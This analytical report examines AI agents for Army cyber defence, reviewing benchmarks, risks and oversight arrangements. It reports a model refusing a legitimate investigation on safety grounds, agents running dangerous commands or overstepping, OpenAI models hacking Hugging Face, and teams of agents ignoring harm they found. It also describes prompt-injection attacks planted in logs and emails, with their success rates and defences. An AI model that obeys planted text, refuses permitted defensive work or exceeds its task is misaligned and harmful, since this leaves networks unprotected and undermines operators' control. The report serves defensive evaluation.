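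Microsoft's main claim is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. That figure is partly calculated, assuming that analysts read only the emails the agent flags and that the agent makes no mistakes. In Microsoft's internal measurements, the agent's accuracy was nearer 80%. At that accuracy, if 20% of emails are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times. Most of the gain comes from skipping emails the agent has cleared.

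Speed didn't clearly improve protection. When the agent was 80% accurate, the combined system caught 70% of malicious emails and analysts without the agent caught 79%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Bono also planted mistakes in the agent's verdicts. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the email too, compared with 17% of those working without the agent. Each analyst saw only one such email, but random assignment makes it fairly likely that the verdict caused the difference.

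Bono concludes that analysts may as well not read the emails the agent clears, since they usually agree with it. But analysts working without the agent caught 83% of the emails it had wrongly cleared, so an independent check can work. However, they also flagged 35% of the harmless emails it had cleared, compared with 14% for analysts who saw its verdict. If the Army has analysts check a sample of IRON's dismissals, it should probably hide IRON's verdict until they have given their own.

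### Investigating an incident

Once an alert looks real, somebody has to find out how the intruder got in, what they changed, and whether they left a way back. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on this. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, broke into ten cloud computers and copied their disks. An agent received one of these copies, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to reconstruct the attack and write a plan for repairing the computer.

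The detection score below covers finding and explaining the problems, and the planning score covers the proposed repairs.

| Model | Maker | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Alibaba | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 54.8% | 31.5% |

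These agents averaged 58.8% of the points for finding persistence mechanisms, compared with 2.1% for a conventional scanner. Persistence mechanisms are the changes an intruder makes to keep access after a restart or clean-up. The agents did better at finding malicious files, processes and connections, averaging 75.4%.

Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions in each scenario triggered alerts. The agents usually found the problems that the alerts pointed to, but often failed to search the rest of the disk. IRON could have the same weakness, because it also starts from alerts. It might remove the program that set off an alert but leave the intruder a second way in.

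Opus 4.7's score covers only nine of the ten computers because the model refused, on safety grounds, to investigate one attack. Counting the refusal as zero would reduce its detection score to about 71%. A refusal during a real attack could be more serious than a wrong answer, and the Army would need another model or an analyst ready to take over.

Wang and colleagues used three AI models, including Opus 4.7 itself, to grade the reports, and averaged the grades to reduce the influence of any one model. The article gives no score for human investigators on the same computers, so it is hard to say whether 79% is better or worse than an analyst would score.

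#### Searching without an alert

Agents did much worse when they had no alert to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to find the exact times of malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average.

Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Simbian tested 11 models in more than 880 runs and that none passed. Simbian, whose chief executive is Kumar, sells AI security software, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*. A poor result for general-purpose models may help Simbian sell a specialised product.

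The scoring is strict. An agent that finds one clear sign of a break-in but doesn't list every malicious event gets a low score, though that sign would be enough for an analyst to raise the alarm. Black Hat MEA adds that the agents had only 50 searches per hunt. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on agents to find attacks that the Army's sensors have missed. IRON mostly has an easier job because it starts with alerts.

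Some well-known tests set narrower tasks. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), a project with several Microsoft researchers, generated 7,542 questions about security logs. Each gives an agent some background on an incident and asks for a fact it can find by following a trail through 57 tables of records. CyberSOCEval, part of a set of tests from Meta, asks multiple-choice questions about malware and threat reports, according to *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* by SentinelOne, a security vendor that took part in the Army's April exercise. A high score on either test would show that a model can interpret evidence, but in a real investigation nobody supplies the question or a list of possible answers.

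#### Use in working security teams

Analysts find these tools useful. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers built with the analysts of a security operations centre, where they worked for more than a year. During the last four months, the analysts reused the assistant's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. That shows they found it convenient and were willing to rely on it, but not that the output was correct. Bono's trial suggests that analysts can accept a mistaken verdict too easily.

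Other tools have done less well. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier AI tool that was designed to explain its results, but analysts seldom used it and it did not make them more accurate.

An older study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), compared how quickly incidents were resolved at 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot and 88 similar ones that hadn't. The adopters were about 30% faster in the third month after adoption, with no significant difference in the first two. All three authors worked for Microsoft, and they acknowledge that something else, such as a bigger security budget, could explain the improvement. Copilot at that time summarised incidents and suggested steps, so the study measures help for analysts rather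 than the independent action the Army wants from IRON.

### Choosing and carrying out a response

All 23 models in Wang and colleagues' test scored lower on planning than on detection. When a plan fell short, it was usually incomplete rather than wrong. It might include stopping a malicious program but leave out replacing the stolen passwords or checking that the computer's normal services still worked. The models only wrote plans, which an analyst could correct before anyone carried them out.

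Barnes (2026), of the company Arc Intelligence, ran four models through 40 simulated incidents each in *OpenSec*. In each incident, an attacker stole a password through a fraudulent email, moved to other computers and tried to take data. The agent could search logs, isolate computers, block internet domains and reset accounts while the attack continued. Some of the evidence contained text meant to mislead the agent.

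| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Average step of first action (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

When the models acted, they always identified the real threat, but they also isolated or blocked things unrelated to it. They checked trustworthy evidence about a target before acting on it in only 38–54% of cases.

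GPT-5.2 made at least one mistake in 82.5% of incidents, but about 30% of its individual actions were wrong, and the other three models had similar rates. That would still be a high error rate for an army. If IRON isolated 100 computers a day with the same accuracy, it would cut off about 30 by mistake.

A current system may do better. The models date from 2025, and the instructions listed every response tool with examples, which may have made the agents more likely to use them. IRON's confidence thresholds should also block some hasty actions. But every incident in the simulation involved a real attack. Most alerts on a live network are false, so an agent that acts too readily would have many more chances to do harm.

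Canale compared automatic containment with human review in the simulated company. Letting the model's verdicts trigger containment stopped 17 attacks, typically within 8.9 minutes, and needed six reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day were taken against harmless activity. Having a person review every alert stopped 32 attacks, but typically took 28.7 minutes and needed 76 reviews a day.

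The slower figure is almost the same as the 29 minutes that the average criminal intruder needs to reach a second computer, according to CrowdStrike, so many intruders would have spread before the analysts stopped them. But the analysts stopped nearly twice as many attacks. This suggests automating the response in the clearest cases and leaving the rest to analysts, as Canale also recommends. The analysts in the test were simulated, so real review times could be quite different.

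#### Simulated networks

Researchers have tested automated defenders in simulated networks for years. The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, public competitions organised by a defence research partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In CAGE-2, from 2022, a defending program chooses a move each turn, such as examining a computer, removing malware from it or restoring it to a clean state. The program loses points for computers the attacker controls and for restoring computers, which interrupts their users.

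Most early entrants trained a program by having it play the game many thousands of times. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes a defender built on a language model that matched the strongest of these programs in CAGE-2 without that training. This is promising for the Army, which can't replay thousands of attacks on every part of its network. However, the programs it matched were entered in 2022, and the defender only has to pick from a short list of moves.

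In another simulation, the agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) planned responses that shortened recovery by 23% compared with leading general-purpose models. Its developers say the test needs more realistic estimates of how long each action takes, so the time saved in practice could be larger or smaller.

### From the tests to an Army network

The agents will probably have some of the same weaknesses on the Army's network. Searches will still come back empty when logs are missing, and a busy analyst may trust a wrong verdict about a laptop as readily as one about an email. The error rates are much less likely to be the same, because they depend on the computers, the data and the attackers.

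#### Unfamiliar systems and attacks

Canale's system found 88% of attacks of the types its detection rules had been tuned to catch, but 17% of attacks of types added afterwards. The Army can also tune IRON on past attacks, but it can't prepare examples of a method that an adversary has never used.

Agents also need local knowledge. *REFINE* (2026), from Baidu and East China Normal University, argues that language-model agents fall short in real security centres because sorting alerts depends on which machines matter, what work is under way and how much risk the organisation accepts. These things change quickly. An Army server might become essential within a day because a unit has started an operation. REFINE updates its agents' instructions from analysts' decisions, and IRON may need something similar.

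Detection also gets harder as an organisation grows. Canale increased the simulated company's activity and staff tenfold, to only 2,000 people. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, one of the better detection methods then found 32% of attacks, down from 62%.

#### Poor data

Canale also tested the detectors on 58 days of real sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre where a red team had carried out attacks. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the detectors raised only one alert that pointed to the red team, and an agent can't judge alerts that the detectors don't raise. The records came from a single source, so there was little to compare them with.

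IRON should have an advantage here because it will combine alerts from several sources, but the Army's old systems may produce incomplete logs or none. In Canale's simulation, one method found 72% of attacks when it had records of what programs did while they ran, and 28% without them. False alarms rose by 64% when the list of device owners was removed.

#### Opponents who adapt

The attacker in Barnes's simulation could choose between a few routes but always moved through the same stages. A state's hackers can watch how the Army responds and try something else, or deliberately mislead the agents.

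*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes more demanding tests, in which AI defenders faced an attacker running on Claude Opus 4.6. The results varied with the network and the quality of the defender's actions, so adding an AI defender did not guarantee better protection. The tests covered only a few networks, and the attackers may have been easier to detect than skilled human intruders.

#### The cost of interrupting operations

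Simulations usually leave out much of what goes wrong when a defender changes a live system. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes a defensive agent that runs on test networks with real industrial controllers, notes that simulations such as CAGE ignore dependencies between programs and commands that fail. On a real network, isolating one server may stop a service on another, or the command may fail and leave the intruder connected.

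Tests also set arbitrary penalties for mistakes. In Barnes's scoring, an agent gains one point for a correct containment action and loses half a point for a wrong one. The Army would have to set IRON's thresholds using its own estimates of the harm from mistakes, because no benchmark can provide them.

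## How could the agents themselves cause harm?

At the Augusta conference, Wayne Sok worried that agents meant to protect the Army's network could give attackers a new way into it. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," he said, according to DefenseScoop. An agent adds to the network's "attack surface", the places where an attacker could get in or interfere, because it reads text from outside and has access to other tools.

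Agents can do damage even when nobody attacks them. IRON could cut off soldiers who are doing their jobs, or do more than the Army asked. An attacker could also steal IRON's access rights, or hide instructions in a log that IRON then follows.

### Wrong responses

The models in Barnes's simulated incidents often isolated or blocked the wrong things, and an attacker may want that to happen. Taking a headquarters offline normally requires breaking into its computers or flooding its connections. If IRON isolates anything that looks infected, an attacker might only need to make healthy computers look infected.

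Barnes expects attackers to plant text in malicious emails and files for this purpose. In Barnes's tests, the most effective kind of planted text influenced the agents' actions 15–25% of the time, depending on the model. Barnes counted only cases where an agent's command contained a detail, such as a computer's name, that came from the planted text alone. Crude attempts to override the agents' instructions worked 0–7% of the time.

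Staged alarms also make IRON's confidence scores too high. Suppose that 60 out of 100 server alerts with a score of 60% are usually real. If an attacker stages another 300 alerts that look the same, only 60 out of 400 are real, or 15%. IRON still gives each alert a score of 60%, so it shuts the servers down, although the true probability is half the 30% threshold in the earlier example.

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a harmful response. *BlueSTAR* gives the example of a stolen account that administrators need for recovering the network, and whose password is stored in services and scheduled tasks throughout it. No safe automatic repair exists, so the agent can only restrict the account. *BlueSTAR* points out that lifting the restriction early lets the attacker back in, but the longer it stays, the more it disrupts legitimate work. The agent has to recognise that it can't finish the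 job, and then hand it to a person.

Practical tests reveal problems that are easy to overlook in planning. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes tests on a cyber range, a network built for practising attacks and defence. The researchers couldn't let the defending agent remove compromised accounts, because the attacker mostly took over the main administrator account, and a machine breaks without it. The simulated users also kept turning computers back on after the agent had turned them off. The researchers eventually disabled this behaviour, though they thought it resembled that of real users with poor security training. The Army won't be able to prevent all such behaviour by soldiers, so IRON should at least tell them why their computers have stopped working.

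#### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known case of a security tool disabling the computers it protects is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024, which did not involve an AI agent. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it small files describing new kinds of behaviour to look for. That day, one of these files supplied 21 pieces of data where the software expected 20. The software then tried to read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024).

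Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows devices were affected, and the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't received it yet, but many of the others were stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. Ten days later, the number of Falcon installations online was back to about 99% of its earlier level.

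CrowdStrike had an automatic checker for such files, but a bug in the checker let this one through. Four earlier files of the same type had worked, so the company trusted the check. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that full new versions of Falcon went out in stages, starting with the company's own computers, and that customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. The small files, meant for responding quickly to new threats, went out without either safeguard.

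The case doesn't show how often agents make mistakes. But IRON will have the same reason to skip slow checks, and patching is one of its functions, so a single bad decision could affect many computers before anyone noticed.

CrowdStrike now releases the small files in stages and gives customers more control over them. The Army could similarly let IRON patch a few computers first, or cap how many it may isolate in one headquarters within ten minutes. An attacker could trigger false alarms to use up the cap before starting the real attack, so IRON should alert an analyst when it reaches the cap rather than just stop.

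### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and the data it works on as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the data, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction.

Security agents are unusually exposed to this because much of what they read comes from attackers. A server usually records the username that someone types even when the sign-in fails, so an outsider with no access to the network can put words into its logs. Attackers can also use email. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of five countries, warns that phishing emails could cause an agent that monitors email to download malware. If IRON copies a log entry containing planted text into a ticket, that text could also influence another agent that looks up the ticket a month later.

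#### How often it works

The largest test was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final answer. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

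A rate of 0.5% is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. In the competition, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. However, the participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. An attacker outside the Army's network would usually have neither advantage, and hundreds of failed attempts would leave plenty of evidence for defenders to find.

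The competition covered office work, coding and similar tasks. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested something closer to IRON: agents that read logs from cloud systems and can run commands to fix what they find. Shah, who works at Amazon but did the study independently, planted instructions in 32 log entries and tried each one five times on eight models. The test intercepted the commands, so none took effect. The table shows how often a model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

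| Model | Told to investigate and fix | Told only to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model matters a great deal, and the Army has not said which models IRON will use. Several of the models Shah tested in April 2026 were already old by then, so current models may resist better. But the difference between the columns is a problem for Griffin, because the Army wants IRON to fix things.

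#### What defences achieve

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) compared simple defences on GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model. The model had to sort log entries into attacks and harmless activity, summarise them, or recommend a response. Without any defence, attacks using text planted in the logs succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. Labelling the log contents as untrusted data reduced this to 17.3%. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases reduced it to 13.2%, and combining the labels with a short list of permitted answers reduced it to 11.8%.

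These averages hide large differences. When the model sorted log entries, the most effective type of injection worked 68% of the time without defences and 15% with labels. But when Pandey and Bhujang also limited the model to a short list of answers, it worked 33% of the time. They suggest that the forced choice made the model more likely to defer to the planted text. Because adding a defence can reduce protection, the Army would have to test the combination it uses.

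Summaries were the weakest point. One type of injection corrupted 96% of them without defences and 38% when the model's answers were restricted. The model usually left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it harmless outright, which an analyst reading the summary would find hard to spot. If IRON's tickets contain summaries written by a model, analysts also need to see the original log entries.

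Ready-made filters did badly in Shah's test. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 planted instructions and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text when it wasn't in a log. AWS's filter doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return, so it couldn't catch any. AWS may provide Griffin with different protection.

A more dependable defence is to limit what an agent can do after it has been fooled. Shah recommends a separate program that checks every command, lets the agent read freely, asks a person to approve any change, and blocks the most dangerous commands. This works even if nobody recognises the injection. Asking a person each time would defeat much of IRON's purpose, but the program could enforce narrower rules, such as letting an agent isolate only the computer the alert came from. Planted text could then no longer make the agent isolate a different computer, but it could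 still cause the agent to dismiss a real attack, because dismissing an alert needs no command.

### Stolen or misused access

IRON can't isolate a laptop or patch a server unless the Army gives it permission, and together these permissions give it a lot of access. The defending agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had administrator passwords, documents describing the layout of the network, and access to the monitoring tools. An intruder who stole all of that would hardly need to explore the network.

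An agent's permission to patch computers could be especially valuable to an attacker who stole it, because they may be able to use it to spread malware through a trusted channel. An agent with permission to block traffic could cut analysts off from their own sensors.

The connections that WWT and Crogl are building between agents and security tools will probably contain some of IRON's keys. A single connecting server is easy to monitor, but if it stores the passwords for 20 tools, an intruder can get them all by breaking into that one machine.

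An agent could reveal data to people who aren't allowed to see it. For example, an investigating agent might have permission to read a general's email logs when a junior technician does not. If the agent answers the technician's questions without checking what the technician may see, anyone who takes over the technician's account can read the logs too. Attackers can also tamper with an agent's software before it reaches the customer. Shah cites a case in which someone planted instructions in an extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, telling the AI to delete cloud storage, servers and user accounts.

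CISA (2026) issued the joint guidance of May with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies advise organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and ideally to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IRON hardly fits that description, even though the National Security Agency and the Army belong to the same department.

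The agencies are open to using agents for defence. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber security, but warned of "cascading failures across interconnected systems". GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* summarises its advice as isolating agents from each other and increasing their autonomy only as the evidence for their safety improves.

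The Army could give each agent its own key, make the keys expire within minutes, and give the agents that read logs read-only access. It could also keep the keys away from the language models entirely by having a connecting server check each request and then add the key. Planted text couldn't trick an agent into revealing the key, because the agent would never have it.

### Agents that exceed their task

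In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Sok called the incident a "reality check" and said that it was unintended, but that the Army also has to prepare for attackers who intend harm.

An IRON agent could overstep in less dramatic ways. If its goal is to check whether an unfamiliar address is dangerous, it might connect to the address, which could reveal to the intruder that the Army has noticed the intrusion. It might also probe the server behind the address, which could belong to a hospital that the intruder has hacked.

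Shah found some evidence that agents can do too much without being tricked. The test included ten ordinary logs with no planted instructions, some describing repairs that people had already finished. Llama 3.3 ran dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with these logs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never carried out a planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the trials with planted text. Shah had told the models that they could fix problems, so they weren't disobeying, but they treated descriptions of problems or old repairs as reasons to act. An IRON agent that reads old tickets could repeat last month's firewall block in the same way.

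The models stopped issuing dangerous commands on the ordinary logs when they were told only to investigate. For agents that must also act, technical limits are safer than instructions. For example, the Army could block an agent's traffic to everything except the tools it needs, so that it couldn't reach the hospital's server.

#### Why a team may check less than one agent

Sok has said Griffin will consist of multiple solutions, so several agents will probably share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

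In one test, agents had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose. In some runs one agent did all the work, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

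With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at three points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models. The Army therefore can't infer how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or from tests of the same team on a different job.

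Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole. When they discovered harm, they were less likely to fix it, and more often ignored it, excused it or treated it as another agent's job. Differences in testing for, discovering and fixing harm accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on the news task.

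Giving the agents a group chat or having them review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with the authority to change anyone's work. This brought the teams close to the single agent's results, except with Opus 4.6 on the news task, where it closed only part of the gap.

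The study covers only Claude models, and its agents wrote software rather than defending a network. But Griffin's agents could easily divide responsibility in the same way. One agent might isolate a headquarters' main server because it looks infected while another restarts the backup server to install a patch. Each decision could be reasonable, but the headquarters would still lose both servers. An agent responsible for the whole could prevent this, but if it can also overrule the others and change their work, its keys become the most valuable to steal. The Army could reduce that risk by letting this agent see everything and stop actions, but not start any.

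### What IRON's required safeguards leave open

The safeguards listed in published accounts of the solicitation include thresholds, a kill switch, an undo function, an audit trail and a zero trust design. They were written mainly to deal with mistakes, and they help less against someone attacking the agents.

| Source of harm | Safeguards that help | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses | Thresholds prevent some; the kill switch and undo function limit the damage | No published cap on how many computers IRON may isolate or patch at once |
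| Prompt injection | The audit trail can help analysts trace it afterwards | No published requirement to test for it or to separate agents that read raw logs from agents that act |
| Stolen or misused access | Zero trust can hold each key to its permissions | No published rules on how broad the permissions are or how long keys last |
| Agents exceeding their task | Zero trust blocks actions without permission; the kill switch can stop some others | No published rule on who checks the combined effect of several agents |

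Confidence thresholds do little against prompt injection, because the planted text can change the confidence an agent reports. If an injection makes an agent rate an attack as 1% likely, the alert falls below every threshold and IRON does nothing. If the text instead leads the agent to act, the agent may report 95% confidence and pass even a cautious threshold.

Someone who stole IRON's key could bypass several safeguards at once. Commands sent straight to Microsoft Defender don't pass through IRON, so no threshold applies, no ticket appears and the kill switch has no effect. The missing ticket could reveal the theft, however, because IRON has to open one for every action. If Defender isolates a laptop in IRON's name and no ticket exists, either IRON has malfunctioned or someone else is using its key. The Army would need a separate program to compare Defender's log with the tickets continuously,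 and a quick way to cancel the key.

The full solicitation or the companies' contracts may deal with some of these gaps, but the pilot could still check for them. The purple-team agents from the other ARDS effort could plant harmless test instructions in logs, stage false alarms and try to use IRON's keys from the wrong computer. The Army could then count how often each attempt succeeds.

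## What may the system do without a human decision?

IRON's published requirements would let it act without human approval when its confidence is above a level set by administrators. The Army has not said what those levels will be or which actions will need a person's approval. People will probably take part in most responses at first. In August, Pugh spoke of agents responding together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", DefenseScoop reported. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons wouldn't prevent the Army from allowing autonomous responses, because it doesn't cover cyber systems.

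### Approval, supervision and preset limits

People can control an agent in three main ways. With approval, often called "human in the loop", the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. With supervision, or "human on the loop", the agent acts unless a human supervisor stops it. With preset limits, or "human out of the loop", the agent acts by itself within rules that people wrote before the alert arrived.

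The supply sergeant's laptop from the earlier example shows the difference. At 02:12, IRON has concluded that the laptop is probably infected.

| Arrangement | What IRON does at 02:12 | What the analyst does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Asks to isolate the laptop | Approves or refuses | The intruder can keep working until the analyst answers |
| Supervision | Announces that it will isolate the laptop at 02:14 | Stops it if the action looks wrong | The analyst may not notice in time |
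| Preset limits | Isolates the laptop at once | Reads the ticket in the morning | A mistake lasts until someone finds it |

IRON's requirements mostly provide for human control through supervision and preset limits. Administrators set the confidence thresholds beforehand, and a supervisor can use the kill switch to stop pending actions at the higher tiers. The published accounts don't mention a person approving each action, though administrators could require this by setting a threshold too high for IRON to pass. Patching doesn't seem to be reserved for people, since SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) lists it among the autonomous actions.

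The Army could also mix the arrangements. For example, IRON could isolate laptops by itself, give two minutes' warning before blocking a busy connection, and need approval before patching a server. The response tiers in the solicitation would suit such a mixture, but officials didn't say in October whether the Army plans one.

Officials also use "human in the loop" loosely. Eubank said in October that all work by ARCYBER's own agents was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop". According to Ceder, staff watch the agents perform routine tasks, and each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. For an agent that runs dozens of searches an hour, a daily check-in is a review of finished work. That may be enough for searching logs, but it would come too late to stop an agent from wrongly isolating a system.

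### Loosening the limits step by step

Eubank treats each agent like a novice human operator. Lawrence quoted him as saying that the agents are "only allowed to do so much", but that as they learn, "we open the framework up". A governance board within ARCYBER decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. In August, human commanders still decided which operational risks machines could handle, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions*.

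All of this applies to the agents that ARCYBER builds itself. The Army has not said that IRON will go through the same board, though that would make sense because ARCYBER will run IRON too.

Granting permission task by task means that an agent good at reading logs isn't automatically allowed to change a firewall. It also keeps people watching while many of the early mistakes happen. Eubank said none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and credited the command's "tight framework". That is encouraging, but he didn't say how many tasks the agents had done or what counts as straying. An agent that wrongly dismissed an attack while staying on its assigned systems would presumably not count as having strayed. Good behaviour within a tight framework is also limited evidence of how the agents would behave in a looser one.

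If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its tasks, and the mistakes are independent, it has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without one. A clean record over 300 tasks is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires a clean record over about 3,000 tasks.

The Army needs the most evidence about drastic actions, which come up least often. If IRON isolated 100 laptops a day, the board would have 3,000 cases within a month. But if IRON had reason to shut down an important server only ten times a year, collecting 300 cases would take 30 years. Staged attacks on a copy of the network could supply more cases, although they would be less realistic. Some of the evidence would also go out of date whenever a supplier changed the model.

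#### The critics and the Army's reply

Public criticism of the Army's cyber agents has mainly targeted ECHOTRIBBLE, the attack programme whose organisers want "minimal human oversight". David Krueger warned about giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats, citing "the known failure modes of the current AI paradigm", Biddle reported. IRON would have a milder version of that mandate. It would act against whatever it judged to be an attack, but only through the Army's own security tools.

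An objection that fits Griffin better comes from David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who has said that autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to give agents more autonomy only as the evidence for their safety improves. Eubank would probably agree in principle, and the dispute is about how much evidence is enough.

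Army officials reply that adversaries already use such agents, and Pugh said the Army would be at a "disadvantage" if it failed to do the same. The Army would still have to decide how quickly to loosen the agents' limits. Competition may make that decision riskier, because an organisation that fears falling behind is tempted to loosen limits before it has the evidence to justify it.

### Should agents have more freedom in wartime?

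After the April exercise, Pugh asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation. He suggested that the Army might have "a different risk appetite" during a conflict, when it faces many attacks, than in peacetime. Eubank told his team to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", according to Breaking Defense, which would presumably set out how much agents may do at each level of danger. ARCYBER doesn't appear to have published such a continuum.

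The main argument for Pugh's idea is that requests for approval pile up during a heavy attack, so each one waits longer and intruders do more damage in the meantime. In the earlier server example, a mistaken shutdown caused 30 units of harm, and a real attack did 20 units of damage while IRON waited for an analyst. With those numbers, IRON should shut the server down without asking once it is at least 58% confident that the attack is real. If a longer queue raises the damage during the wait to 60 units, the required confidence falls to 32%.

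But mistakes can also do more harm in wartime, because a unit may depend on the server for its orders. If the harm from a mistaken shutdown doubles to 60 units, the level returns to 49%. A conflict might justify giving the system much more autonomy over a server that holds old training records but hardly any more over one that carries orders, so a single wartime setting for the whole network would be too crude.

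An adversary could also exploit the change by launching a noisy wave of attacks, waiting for the Army to loosen IRON's limits, and then staging false alarms so that IRON disconnects healthy computers. The Army could make this harder by requiring a commander to approve the looser limits and having them expire after a few hours.

The Army would also have used the wartime settings least. If IRON normally acts alone only at 95% confidence, months of peacetime records won't show much about what happens when it acts alone at 40%. The Army would need to try the looser settings in exercises first.

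### Would a person catch the agent's mistakes?

An approval step makes IRON safer only if the person refuses the requests that should be refused. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's judgement despite evidence against it, makes such refusals less likely.

Bono's trial of Microsoft's email agent measured something similar. Going by its results, analysts who see the agent's verdict would catch about 54 of every 100 attacks that the agent had wrongly dismissed, while analysts who judge independently would catch about 83. The human check was useful, but much weaker than the formal process would suggest.

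The trial does not show how often analysts would make the opposite mistake of approving a wrong isolation. They might be more careful because they know that isolating a computer will interrupt somebody's work, or less careful because they would be blamed for refusing if the attack turned out to be real.

Alert fatigue makes the problem worse. People pay less attention to alerts when they get many and few of them matter, and requests for approval could have the same effect. Suppose IRON asks for approval 1,000 times a day and is right 99% of the time. At five minutes per request, reviewing them would take 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten analysts, who would find at most ten mistakes. At 30 seconds per request, it would take just over eight hours, but nobody can repeat an investigation in 30 seconds, so the analyst would have little choice but to trust IRON.

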